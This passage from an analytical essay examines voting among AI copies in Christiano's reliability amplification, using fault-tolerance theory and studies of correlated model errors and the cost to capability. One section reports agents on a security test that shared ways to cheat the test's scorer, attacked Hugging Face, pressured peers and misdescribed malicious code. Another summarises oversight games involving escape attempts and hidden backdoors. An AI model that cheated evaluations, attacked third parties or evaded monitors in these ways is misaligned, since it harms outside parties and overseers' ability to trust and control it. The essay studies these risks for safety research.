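In all of these theorems, a gate gives a wrong result with a probability that does not depend on the inputs or on the other gates. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) calls this error model "unrealistic in many situations", and von Neumann noted that faults in real machines depend on each other and on the state of the network. Most of the exact limits also apply only to formulas, which are circuits where each gate passes its output to just one other gate. Unger conjectured that his limit holds for circuits in general but did not prove it.

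"Reliable" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use: the output is right more than half the time by some fixed margin, however long the computation. Just below 1/6 that margin is tiny, so 16.7% is not an acceptable error rate for an AI judge. A judge's error rate also can't be known exactly, and without that knowledge, reliable computation with three-input gates is guaranteed only up to an error rate of about 8.4%.

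The assumption that matters most for AI calls is that a gate can garble a unanimous vote as easily as a divided one. A language model that reads three identical answers will rarely report a fourth. Suppose that an AI judge always gets unanimous votes right and errs with probability η only when the copies split two to one. The group then fails with probability

ε³ + 3ε²(1−ε)(1−η) + 3ε(1−ε)²η.

For any ε below 1/2, this is less than ε exactly when η is below 1/3. The floor also disappears. When failures are rare, the group's failure rate is about 3ηε, so η plays the same role as the recognition error. With ε at 1% and η at 10%, the group again fails about 0.32% of the time, compared with 10% for von Neumann's gate.

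The model may also be too favorable to the judge. A wrong input to a circuit is only a wrong bit, but a failing copy can write an answer meant to mislead the judge, so η may be highest when a copy has failed.

The requirement that the vote be more reliable than the work does carry over. Oestereich and Galvão point out that in Hajek and Weller's scheme, the computing gates may fail at any rate below 1/2 as long as the majority gates stay under their limit. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (Shutty, Wootters and Hayden, 2020) analysed circuits with noisy AND gates and flawless XOR gates, which report whether two bits differ. Even with flawless XOR gates, the limit for the AND gates was still 1/6. A majority gate built from these parts needs an AND gate, so it is noisy too. Similarly, a developer who surrounds an AI judge with dependable software is still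 limited by the judge's errors if every verdict passes through the judge.

### Counting with ordinary code

The simplest way to avoid a noisy vote is to have an ordinary program count the answers. A computer almost never miscounts, so η is close to zero, and the threshold returns to 1/2 for two possible answers and to the plurality condition for more. The floor then nearly disappears, and the failure probability falls exponentially as copies are added.

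But a program can only count answers that it can match. This is easy for multiple-choice letters and whole numbers, but harder when one answer can be written in several forms, because the forms split the vote. Suppose 25% of copies write the correct answer as "1/2", 25% write it as "0.5", and 30% give the same wrong answer. A program that matches only identical text counts the two correct forms separately, so the wrong answer leads. The gap γ falls from 20 percentage points to −5, and adding copies makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Converting all answers to a standard form before counting solves this case, but no such conversion exists for essays, research plans or most computer programs.

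For such open-ended work, AI calls still have to judge the answers, but no single call has to decide the outcome. In Christiano's approval vote, each copy makes its own judgments and a program can add up the approvals. A mistaken judgment then changes only one vote, much as a faulty line in von Neumann's bundle changes one signal among many. Separate judges can vote too. If a single AI judge errs on 10% of verdicts, whether or not the copies agree, the overall error rate can't fall below 10%. If three such judges err independently in choosing between the same two answers, and a program takes the majority verdict, that minimum drops to 2.8%.

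## Failures that copies share and failures of a stronger copy

### Every input has to pass the threshold

As noted earlier, a low average failure rate does not guarantee that a vote helps, because some inputs may still be above the failure threshold. Suppose that a system fails 1% of the time on 90% of inputs and 60% of the time on the other 10%. Its average failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

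With two possible answers, a vote among three copies barely lowers this average, to about 6.5%, and a vote among very many copies raises it to 10%.

A few hard inputs can remove most of the benefit of voting. If 1% of inputs have the 60% failure rate and the rest have a 1% rate, three votes reduce the average failure rate by a factor of 2.3, compared with 34 on the easy inputs alone.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post. He suggested that security amplification is meant to handle questions that reliably break a copy, while reliability amplification is meant to handle failures of motivation that do not depend on the input. He was still puzzled, because he would expect a copy's motivation to fail in response to some particular input. He asked why a copy would have any failure probability at all if no input reliably corrupts it.

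Christiano replied in the same discussion that his problem statement requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs. This definition doesn't average over inputs, so the system above is not 6.9%-close to benign. A vote helps on a question exactly when a copy's failure probability on that question is below the threshold. With a recognition error of 0.1, the threshold is 41.2%, so the vote does harm on any input where a copy fails 45% of the time.

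Disagreement among the copies gives some warning of a hard input. With two possible answers, three copies split 72% of the time on an input with a 60% failure rate, but only 3% of the time on one with a 1% rate. If the group refuses to answer whenever it splits, its failure rate in the first example drops from 6.9% to about 2.2%, and it refuses about a tenth of all inputs. But the group still fails without warning when every copy gives the same wrong answer.

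### When copies fail together

Failures cluster on hard inputs even if the copies act independently on each input. In the first example, a copy that fails was probably given a hard input, so a second copy given the same input fails 52% of the time instead of 6.9%. Copies can also share a flaw, such as a false belief or a bad habit from training. Another reader of Christiano's post observed that combining three identical agents is not useful.

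A simple model of shared failure splits each copy's failure probability into two parts. A share ρ of its failures strikes all copies at once, and the rest strike each copy independently. A majority of three then fails if the shared failure occurs or if two independent failures coincide, which has a probability of about

ρε + 3((1−ρ)ε)².

Let R be the factor by which a round of reliability amplification divides the failure probability. If ε is 1% and a tenth of failures are shared, shared failures contribute 0.1% and independent failures contribute 0.024%, so the group fails about 0.124% of the time and R is about 8. If all failures were independent, R would be about 34.

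The second term contains ε² and the first only ε, so the first dominates as the copies improve. Making each copy ten times more reliable cuts the coinciding failures a hundredfold but the shared ones only tenfold. The group fails at a rate of at least ρε, so R cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Share of failures that strike all copies (ρ) | R when ε = 1% | R when ε = 0.01% | Upper limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|
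| 0 | 34 | 3,300 | none |
| 5% | 13 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Recognition errors also limit R to a constant, but the group can reduce them by voting again. More votes do nothing about shared failures. In the worked example, about 80% of the failures that remain after the first vote are shared, and these strike a group of nine or twenty-seven copies just as they strike three. Even unlimited voting can therefore cut failures at most tenfold, only just enough to offset one step that combines ten decisions. When both problems are present, the limit for a single vote is

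1/(ρ + 3q(1−ρ)),

which is about 2.7 if ρ and q are both 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to any set of backup protections. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would. Even if only 1% of each safeguard's failures are shared by all ten, they fail together about once in a thousand cases, ten million times as often as independent safeguards. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including iterated amplification, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they might fail.

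### How often language models make the same mistake

For rare failures, ρ is almost equal to the correlation between two copies' failures, which researchers can measure. Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model reconsider their answers alone, and the results imply correlations of about 0.21 to 0.38. If rare harmful failures were equally correlated, R could be at most 2.6 to 4.7. After debate, the correlation was 0.90 or higher on questions where the copies had disagreed at first, and probably higher still over all questions.

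Making the copies' outputs more random may not do much to reduce the failures they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompts and the sampling settings did not fix this.

A developer might instead use voters from different companies. Kim and colleagues tested whether that makes errors independent. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models shared wrong answers more often if they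 had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Shared errors also weaken the judging step. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In Christiano's vote, two sound copies could likewise approve a bad proposal because they share the mistake in it, without anyone deceiving them.

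Some of this agreement is due to the questions, since even unrelated models tend to pick a wrong option that looks especially plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They ran 38 models five times on every question in ten benchmarks. They then calculated how often each pair of models should give the same wrong answer, given each model's error rate and how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum.

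The pairs of models whose writing was most alike had an average excess agreement score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least alike. Tieman and Markou measured this likeness by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and checking how many patterns two models had in common. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the excess agreement, though the study shows only an association. For voting, the corrected scores also understate the problem, because they treat agreement on a tempting wrong answer as chance, even though the vote still fails when all the voters choose that answer.

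In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

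Part of the gap between the vote and the best model arose because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. The result still shows a weakness in the simple shared-failure model. All 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, but the vote failed on 15.7%. A wrong answer can win if only about half the models give it, so counting only the questions that every model fails underestimates the vote's failure rate.

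Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The comparison may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every forecaster.

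All of these studies measured honest mistakes, most of them frequent. Christiano was concerned with rare, deliberate sabotage, which could be more or less correlated across copies than these mistakes are. A random lapse in one copy might not occur in the others, but a bad motive acquired in training would be present in all of them.

### A failure that spread through conversation

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about deliberate misbehaviour. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which had to break into a program through a particular flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software through the same internal system. Some agents noticed traces of others there and turned the system into a message board.

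METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

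Almost all of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The agents shared the same training, and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so most might have been willing to cheat even without communicating. But the particular attack clearly spread through messages. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and later devised a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal unrelated data. After another agent reproduced the attack and posted it, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to use it.

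Some agents also pressured others. Those acting as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into experiments that could ruin their own tasks. They argued, for example, that an agent the scorer would disqualify anyway had nothing to lose.

METR could not separate the effect of the copies' shared disposition from the effect of their conversation. OpenAI had set the period for the investigation and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun the tasks on it without a message board. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate ρ, but it does show that many copies of one model can recognise an action as wrong and still take part.

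Christiano's procedure deliberately gives the copies a channel of this kind. To see the effect, suppose that one failing copy wins over the rest of its group with probability s. As long as failures are rare, a group of N copies fails with a probability of about

Nεs.

For three copies this is 3εs, so s acts as a recognition error, and the vote stops helping once s reaches 1/3. Adding copies makes the result more reliable when they vote silently and fail independently, but when they talk, each new copy is another possible source of a bad idea. If each of 1,200 copies has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, there is a 70% chance that at least one does. Having more sound copies might strengthen resistance and lower s, but in the attack on Hugging Face hundreds of participants offered little resistance.

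The comparison with three deliberating copies is limited because Christiano's copies would have instructions to look for sabotage, while the agents on the board shared an obstacle and a reason to cheat. One agent did judge the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

Even a copy told to check may be too lenient with copies like itself. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, and the AI reader's account did not make the deception clear. A second AI, asked to review the case, made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the submission. Voting does not correct this kind of recognition error.

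One precaution is to have the copies that discuss a problem submit their proposals to fresh copies that have not seen the discussion. A failing copy could still write a persuasive proposal, but it could not answer objections or build a coalition among the voters. But the fresh copies would also miss whatever the discussion had exposed.

### A failing copy with more ability

Christiano's method also requires the copies to have roughly equal ability, and he thought any method would probably need this. If a system is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence, a group of three copies will sometimes consist of two humans and a superintelligence, which would probably have far more than a third of the influence on the result.

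The failing copy wouldn't even need to win approval for its own plan. In the payroll example, copy A proposed rewriting the faulty line and copy B proposed restoring yesterday's version. Suppose yesterday's version has three employees' old bank details, and only the failing copy, C, has noticed. A and B are sound, and neither repair looks suspicious, so they approve both, which would normally produce a tie. C also approves B's repair, which wins 3–2, and three people's salaries go to the wrong accounts.

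To put a number on this, let f be the chance that a sound copy's proposal contains a serious flaw that only the failing copy can see. A random choice between two such proposals picks a flawed one with probability f. The failing copy can choose the flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the probability to

1 − (1−f)² ≈ 2f.

The increase is small for a single decision, but it accumulates over a long task. With f at 0.1%, a hundred random choices have a 9.5% chance of including at least one flawed proposal. This rises to 18.1% if a failing copy takes part in every vote. Sound copies could prevent the increase if they were as capable as the failing copy, because they would see the same flaws and vote for the better proposal. They could not prevent it if the failing copy were much cleverer than they are.

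Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how weaker models fare against stronger opponents. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it:

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to find one hidden enemy.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
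- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They used each model's rating on a public chatbot leaderboard as its general ability and estimated separate ratings for attack and defence in each game. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the success probabilities multiply. The results below are for a final opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

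| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time.

Greater general ability does not automatically make a failing copy better at deception. In the games Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better than weaker ones, but stronger attackers did not. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than inspectors did, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

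The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of the rating advantage the sound copies would need over the failing copy in Christiano's vote. To keep the recognition error q below 1/3, they must beat the failing copy more than two times in three, which takes an advantage of about 120 points. Keeping q below 1/30 takes about 585. These ratings measure skill at the contest of exposing a bad proposal, so copies with equal general ability could still have an advantage. The advantage would have to come from outnumbering the failing copy, or from the task being easier to check than to sabotage.

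The results from Engels and colleagues are only partly comparable. In three of the four games, one overseer works alone, while Christiano's vote has two sound copies against one failing copy. The opponent in the games is always hostile, so the success rates apply only to the rare groups that contain a failing copy. Copies of one system should also differ in ability by far less than 400 points. The percentages come from fitted lines, and the researchers tested only single steps, using models instructed to behave badly. Success in a real chain could be higher or lower if one step affects the next.

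If developers mix different models to reduce shared failures, the voters can still end up unequal in ability. Kim and colleagues found that the most capable models were also the most likely to share mistakes, which makes this inequality hard to avoid. Weaker voters may make more independent errors, but they are also less able to recognise a stronger model's sabotage.

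## What copies lose in ability when they work as voters

Voting uses time and effort that the copies could have spent on the task. The capability cost, Δ, of one round of reliability amplification is the difference in ability between a single copy with its full resources and the group, ignoring how often either fails. Christiano gave no unit for ability. Most experiments report accuracy, but halvings of thinking time are often more informative. If a group does only as well as one copy would with half the time, Δ is one halving.

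### Where the ability goes

The most obvious loss is time. In the payroll example, a copy working alone could spend the whole hour tracing the fault. A voter also has to explain its repair, read two others, criticise them and vote. If that takes 20 minutes, only 40 are left for the fault. In ordinary redundant computing, by contrast, each run still does the whole calculation. Christiano noted that his copies would have less time to think and did not know whether anything could offset this.

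Thinking in parallel also can't fully replace thinking in sequence. Three copies that each think for an hour do three hours of thinking, but none of them reaches an idea that takes two hours of failed attempts to find. The group also needs a plan that every copy can continue, so it has to give up any plan that only the copy that came up with it could carry out.

Some skills are lost entirely when the work is split up, and Wei Dai gave translation as an example. A person who learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but can't fully explain how, so they can't divide the job among helpers who each follow a few rules. Christiano's approach to security amplification splits the sentence so that no translator sees all of it, which makes the translation worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system may retain no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary.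 Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the system could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

This last loss counts towards Δ only if the developer combines voting with a scheme that splits the input. Voting alone does not cause it. If three translators each read the whole sentence and then vote on their versions, they can still use all their knowledge of French.

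### Two kinds of budget

The size of Δ depends on what the developer holds fixed. Christiano's problem statement fixes the time but not the number of copies. The copies run in parallel, so adding one does not slow the others. Most experiments instead fix the total computation, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), so each extra copy leaves less computation for the others.

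Suppose three copies spend a quarter of their time on discussion and voting. With a 24-hour time limit, each copy thinks for 18 hours, a loss of about 0.4 halvings compared with working alone. If the copies instead share 24 hours of computation, each gets 8 hours and thinks for 6, a loss of two halvings. With nine copies, the loss stays at 0.4 halvings under the time limit but rises to 3.6 under the fixed total.

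This assumes that a larger group needs no more time for discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing AI groups with single systems, worked out how many tokens a discussion uses. If K copies speak in each of T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the discussion costs as much as

KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r

separate attempts by one copy. Here r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. If r is one half, three copies that answer, read each other's answers and answer again cost as much as nine silent attempts. Nine copies doing the same cost as much as 54. Under a time limit, the extra copies are therefore free only if they stay silent or if each reads just a few of the others' messages.

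### When short attempts do not add up to a long one

On some tasks, no number of short attempts can replace one long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle with two separate, equally long paths whose points are listed in scrambled order. The solver is given one end of a path and must say which of two other endpoints lies on the same path. In their simplified model of reasoning, each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the paths are 100 links long, 99 lookups always give the answer. With 49 or fewer, the solver is right exactly half the time.

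A solver that fails 50% of the time on a two-answer question is exactly at the failure threshold, so a vote among a million such solvers is still no better than chance. The solvers all work correctly, but none has had enough time to learn anything about the answer.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then added forks, where the solver has to guess which way to go. When there are many forks, a run with slightly more than a threshold number of lookups nearly always succeeds. A run about a quarter shorter does only slightly better than chance, and its advantage shrinks exponentially with the number of forks. The number of voters needed grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so it increases exponentially with the number of forks.

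The experiments followed the same pattern. Small models trained to write out a full search, including dead ends, solved every five-stage test puzzle, while models trained to write only the shortest path solved none in a single attempt. Three larger open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did better than guessing, and voting helped only after that point. Once the reasoning was long enough, extending it brought diminishing returns, and extra attempts became the better use of computation.

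*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with dividing the work among agents. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In the dividing group, each agent receives one bit. Pairs of agents combine their results, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so a string of 1,024 bits takes ten rounds. In the voting group, each agent sees the whole string but may write only about as many steps as the dividing group has rounds.

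The dividing group needs N agents to be right every time. The voting group needs at least about

2^(N^c)

agents, where c is a positive constant that depends on the model's design. This number is super-polynomial, meaning that it eventually exceeds any fixed power of N. The proof treats each voter as a circuit with a fixed number of layers, because a model that writes so few steps can do little work in sequence. The vote adds just one majority gate at the end. Aspnes and colleagues had proved in 1991 that such a circuit must be enormous to compute parity exactly.

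The theorem implies little about strings of ordinary length. In the proof, c is 1/(4d) for a circuit with d layers, so with ten layers N^c is only about 1.4 for a string of a million bits. The result also covers only voters that never make a mistake, though Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for voters with good but imperfect accuracy. Their experiments are more informative about practical sizes. With Llama 3.3 70B, the group that divided the work was consistently more accurate than a majority vote, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

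Voting preserves reliability but adds no depth of reasoning. Depth comes from dividing the work among agents, which multiplies failures because one wrong bit reverses the answer. If each of 100 agents flips its result 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong 43% of the time, even though pairs of errors cancel out.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a single agent can imitate any group by taking each member's turn in order, using about the same total computation. So when total computation is fixed, a group can't beat the best single agent by more than a constant factor. When time is limited instead, a group can be much faster, but only on some tasks. With 32 agents, computing the parity of 1,024 bits takes roughly 37 steps instead of about a thousand. A group may be no faster on a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", because each lookup depends on the result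 of the one before.

### When a vote is worth the computation

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) derived a rule for choosing between more copies and longer thinking when the total computation is fixed. It applies to two-answer questions on which a copy does only slightly better than chance. A copy's lead is its probability of giving the right answer minus its probability of giving the wrong one. A vote among three independent copies multiplies a small lead by 1.5, so one copy that thinks three times as long is better if the extra thinking multiplies its lead by more than 1.5.

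For example, a copy that fails 45% of the time has a lead of 10 percentage points. A majority vote of three such copies fails 42.5% of the time. If tripling one copy's thinking time brings its failure probability below 42.5%, the developer should do that instead of using a vote.

Shared errors and garbled messages make voting less useful. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 1.35. If the copies are independent but more than a sixth of the messages arrive garbled, the multiplier falls below 1 and each vote reduces the lead. Von Neumann found the same one-sixth limit for majority gates. Liu and colleagues tested their rule in simulations, not on language models.

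The rule is less informative about the rare failures that concerned Christiano. To match an ideal vote among three copies, a copy that fails 1% of the time would have to think long enough to cut its failures 34-fold. Longer thinking is unlikely to do that for lapses unrelated to the question's difficulty. Voting benefits able copies that occasionally lapse, while weak copies on hard questions usually need more time.

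### Single copies and groups on the same budget

Comparing accuracy on equal budgets combines two effects. Each copy in the group has less time to think, but a vote or a judge removes some of the errors. The difference in accuracy therefore tends to understate Δ. If a group ties with a single copy, the two effects cancel out.

In *L1* (2025), which trained models to reason for a requested length, majority voting was almost always less accurate than a single longer chain of reasoning with the same total number of tokens. Voting still improved some models by more than 10% when it was added to their usual thinking.

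In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a broader comparison, using two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A group of copies had to share the allowance of thinking tokens that a single copy could use alone. The design closest to a vote was the ensemble, in which several copies answer independently and a judge picks one answer. In the debate design, two copies answer and criticise each other before another call to the model gives the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the models and both sets of questions.

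| Thinking tokens allowed | One copy | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The ensemble with 5,000 tokens did slightly worse than one copy with 1,000, and with 2,000 tokens it did worse than one copy with 500. Because its copies shared the allowance, the ensemble needed four or five times as much computation to do about as well as a single copy. The loss in accuracy depended on how much a single copy gained from extra tokens. At 1,000 tokens the ensemble was 8.5 percentage points behind, but at 10,000 it was only 0.6 points behind, because a single copy gained almost nothing from tokens beyond the first thousand.

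Single copies often used less of the token allowance than groups did. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens per question when it worked alone and 530 when it worked through a sequence of subtasks, though Tran and Kiela warn that token counts for Gemini are approximate. The comparison may therefore have favored the groups.

Debate led by a wide margin at 100 tokens because that allowance was too small for a single copy to reason usefully. At the other five limits, debate trailed by an average of 1.4 points, though it won in some individual cases. On the harder set of questions with 5,000 tokens, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. But the single copy reached 45.5% when Tran and Kiela told it to analyse the question more thoroughly before answering, so most of debate's advantage may have come from extra thinking.

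Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect single copies to perform better. A message summarizes its author's context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does. An ideal reader would therefore always do at least as well with the full context. Real models are not ideal readers, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this kind of argument can't be used to determine which method does better with limited computation.

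Tran and Kiela tested this limit by corrupting Qwen3-30B's context. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a group that worked in steps overtook the single copy. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single copy still did better, even at the heaviest level of corruption. Groups may therefore help when the input is misleading enough to derail a single copy's reasoning.

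The two approaches also failed in different ways. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only when it worked alone and 72 correctly only when it worked in steps. The stepwise group considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single copy, which sometimes led it to an answer the single copy had missed. But it also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases, the group wrote down the right answer and then left it out of its final response.

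### Agents that use tools

Results vary much more when agents search the web, edit files or run programs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared single agents with four group designs and gave each the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. In the design closest to Christiano's procedure, agents discuss the task as equals and reach a consensus.

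| Task | Single agent | Group discussion | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | +26.0 |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 49.4% | −2.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | −23.6 |

Groups did best in finance because the work divides naturally. One agent can study company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A group with a coordinator reached 63.1%, slightly more than the discussion group. This gain comes from examining more information, which is closer to capability amplification than to a vote among copies doing the same job.

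In Minecraft, every group design did worse than the single agent. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third job needed an agent. Each step depended on the last, and messages used up computation that the agents needed to track the materials.

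The worst design, in which agents work alone and a program joins their outputs, solved 17.0% of the Minecraft tasks. That design had no vote or other step that compared the answers or rejected bad ones, so its result doesn't show that silent voting fails.

Although the limits were again equal, discussion groups averaged 26.1 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. Their average success rate over all the tasks was only about one percentage point higher, at 47.7% compared with 46.6%. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a trend across the designs in which going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns.

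Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this only loosely, since discussion helped with office work even though a single agent solved 62.9% of those tasks. The statistical evidence that groups lose more as single agents improve also weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Whether the steps of a task depend on each other seems to predict Δ better than the 45% figure does.

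### Extra attempts and discussion

A group can beat a single attempt just because it makes several attempts, even if the discussion does harm. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects by comparing the group with both a single attempt and a vote without discussion. In results from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, and the same group was right 71.5% of the time after debating. The extra attempts added nearly 8 points, and the discussion took away about 3.

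These numbers give a rough idea of Δ under Christiano's time limit. A silent vote takes no thinking time from any copy, so its Δ is close to zero on questions with one right answer, where a program can count the votes. The loss in ability comes from discussion, and here it was about 3 points. This loss is harder to avoid in open-ended work, because the copies have to understand and judge one another's proposals.

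Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 group results from nine published studies. The groups were on average 4.2 points less accurate than a silent vote or a single system on a matched budget. Of 123 groups that had beaten a single attempt, 53 did no better than a silent vote. Groups were more accurate on average in only one study, by 2 points. Six of the nine studies were designed to check claims about the benefits of groups, so the 4.2-point average does not represent the whole field.

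*PACE* also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five copies that debated for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time. Sixteen copies that voted without debating were right 58.1% of the time and used almost 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is too small to show which method is better on that measure. After debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts, so debate removed much of the disagreement that the developer could have used to detect errors.

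The largest loss came from splitting the evidence among the copies. In a second task, five copies had to choose the best of four candidates. Each copy saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate, and two private facts that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. The debating group used more than 23,000 tokens and chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. All five copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

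As in the translation example, the group had all the information it needed but no member saw all of it, and here the loss was measured. Newer models can probably pool their evidence better, but even the honest groups in Yan and colleagues' experiments failed in more than a quarter of runs. A developer who splits inputs for security may therefore lose far more ability from the split than from the vote itself.

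## Regaining ability without losing reliability

Voting makes a system more reliable but less able, and capability amplification does the reverse. Christiano's plan alternates the two, so it can succeed only if some mix of them improves both reliability and ability. He stated this as a condition on four quantities but gave no numbers. The thresholds and tables below follow from his model, but he did not publish them.

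### The price of reliability

One round of reliability amplification divides the failure probability by a factor R and costs an amount of ability Δ. One round of capability amplification multiplies the failure probability by R′ and adds an amount of ability Δ′. Christiano's condition is

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The logarithms appear because amounts of ability add up while changes in failure probability multiply. With base-ten logarithms, the left-hand side is the ability a developer gains for each tenfold rise in failure probability, and the right-hand side is the ability the developer gives up for each tenfold cut.

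To derive the condition, suppose the developer runs x rounds of capability amplification and y votes. Ability rises overall if xΔ′ > yΔ, which means that x/y must be greater than Δ/Δ′. Failures fall overall if y log R > x log R′, which means that x/y must be less than log R/log R′. A suitable mix exists exactly when there is room between these two limits:

Δ/Δ′ < log R/log R′.

Rearranging this gives Christiano's condition.

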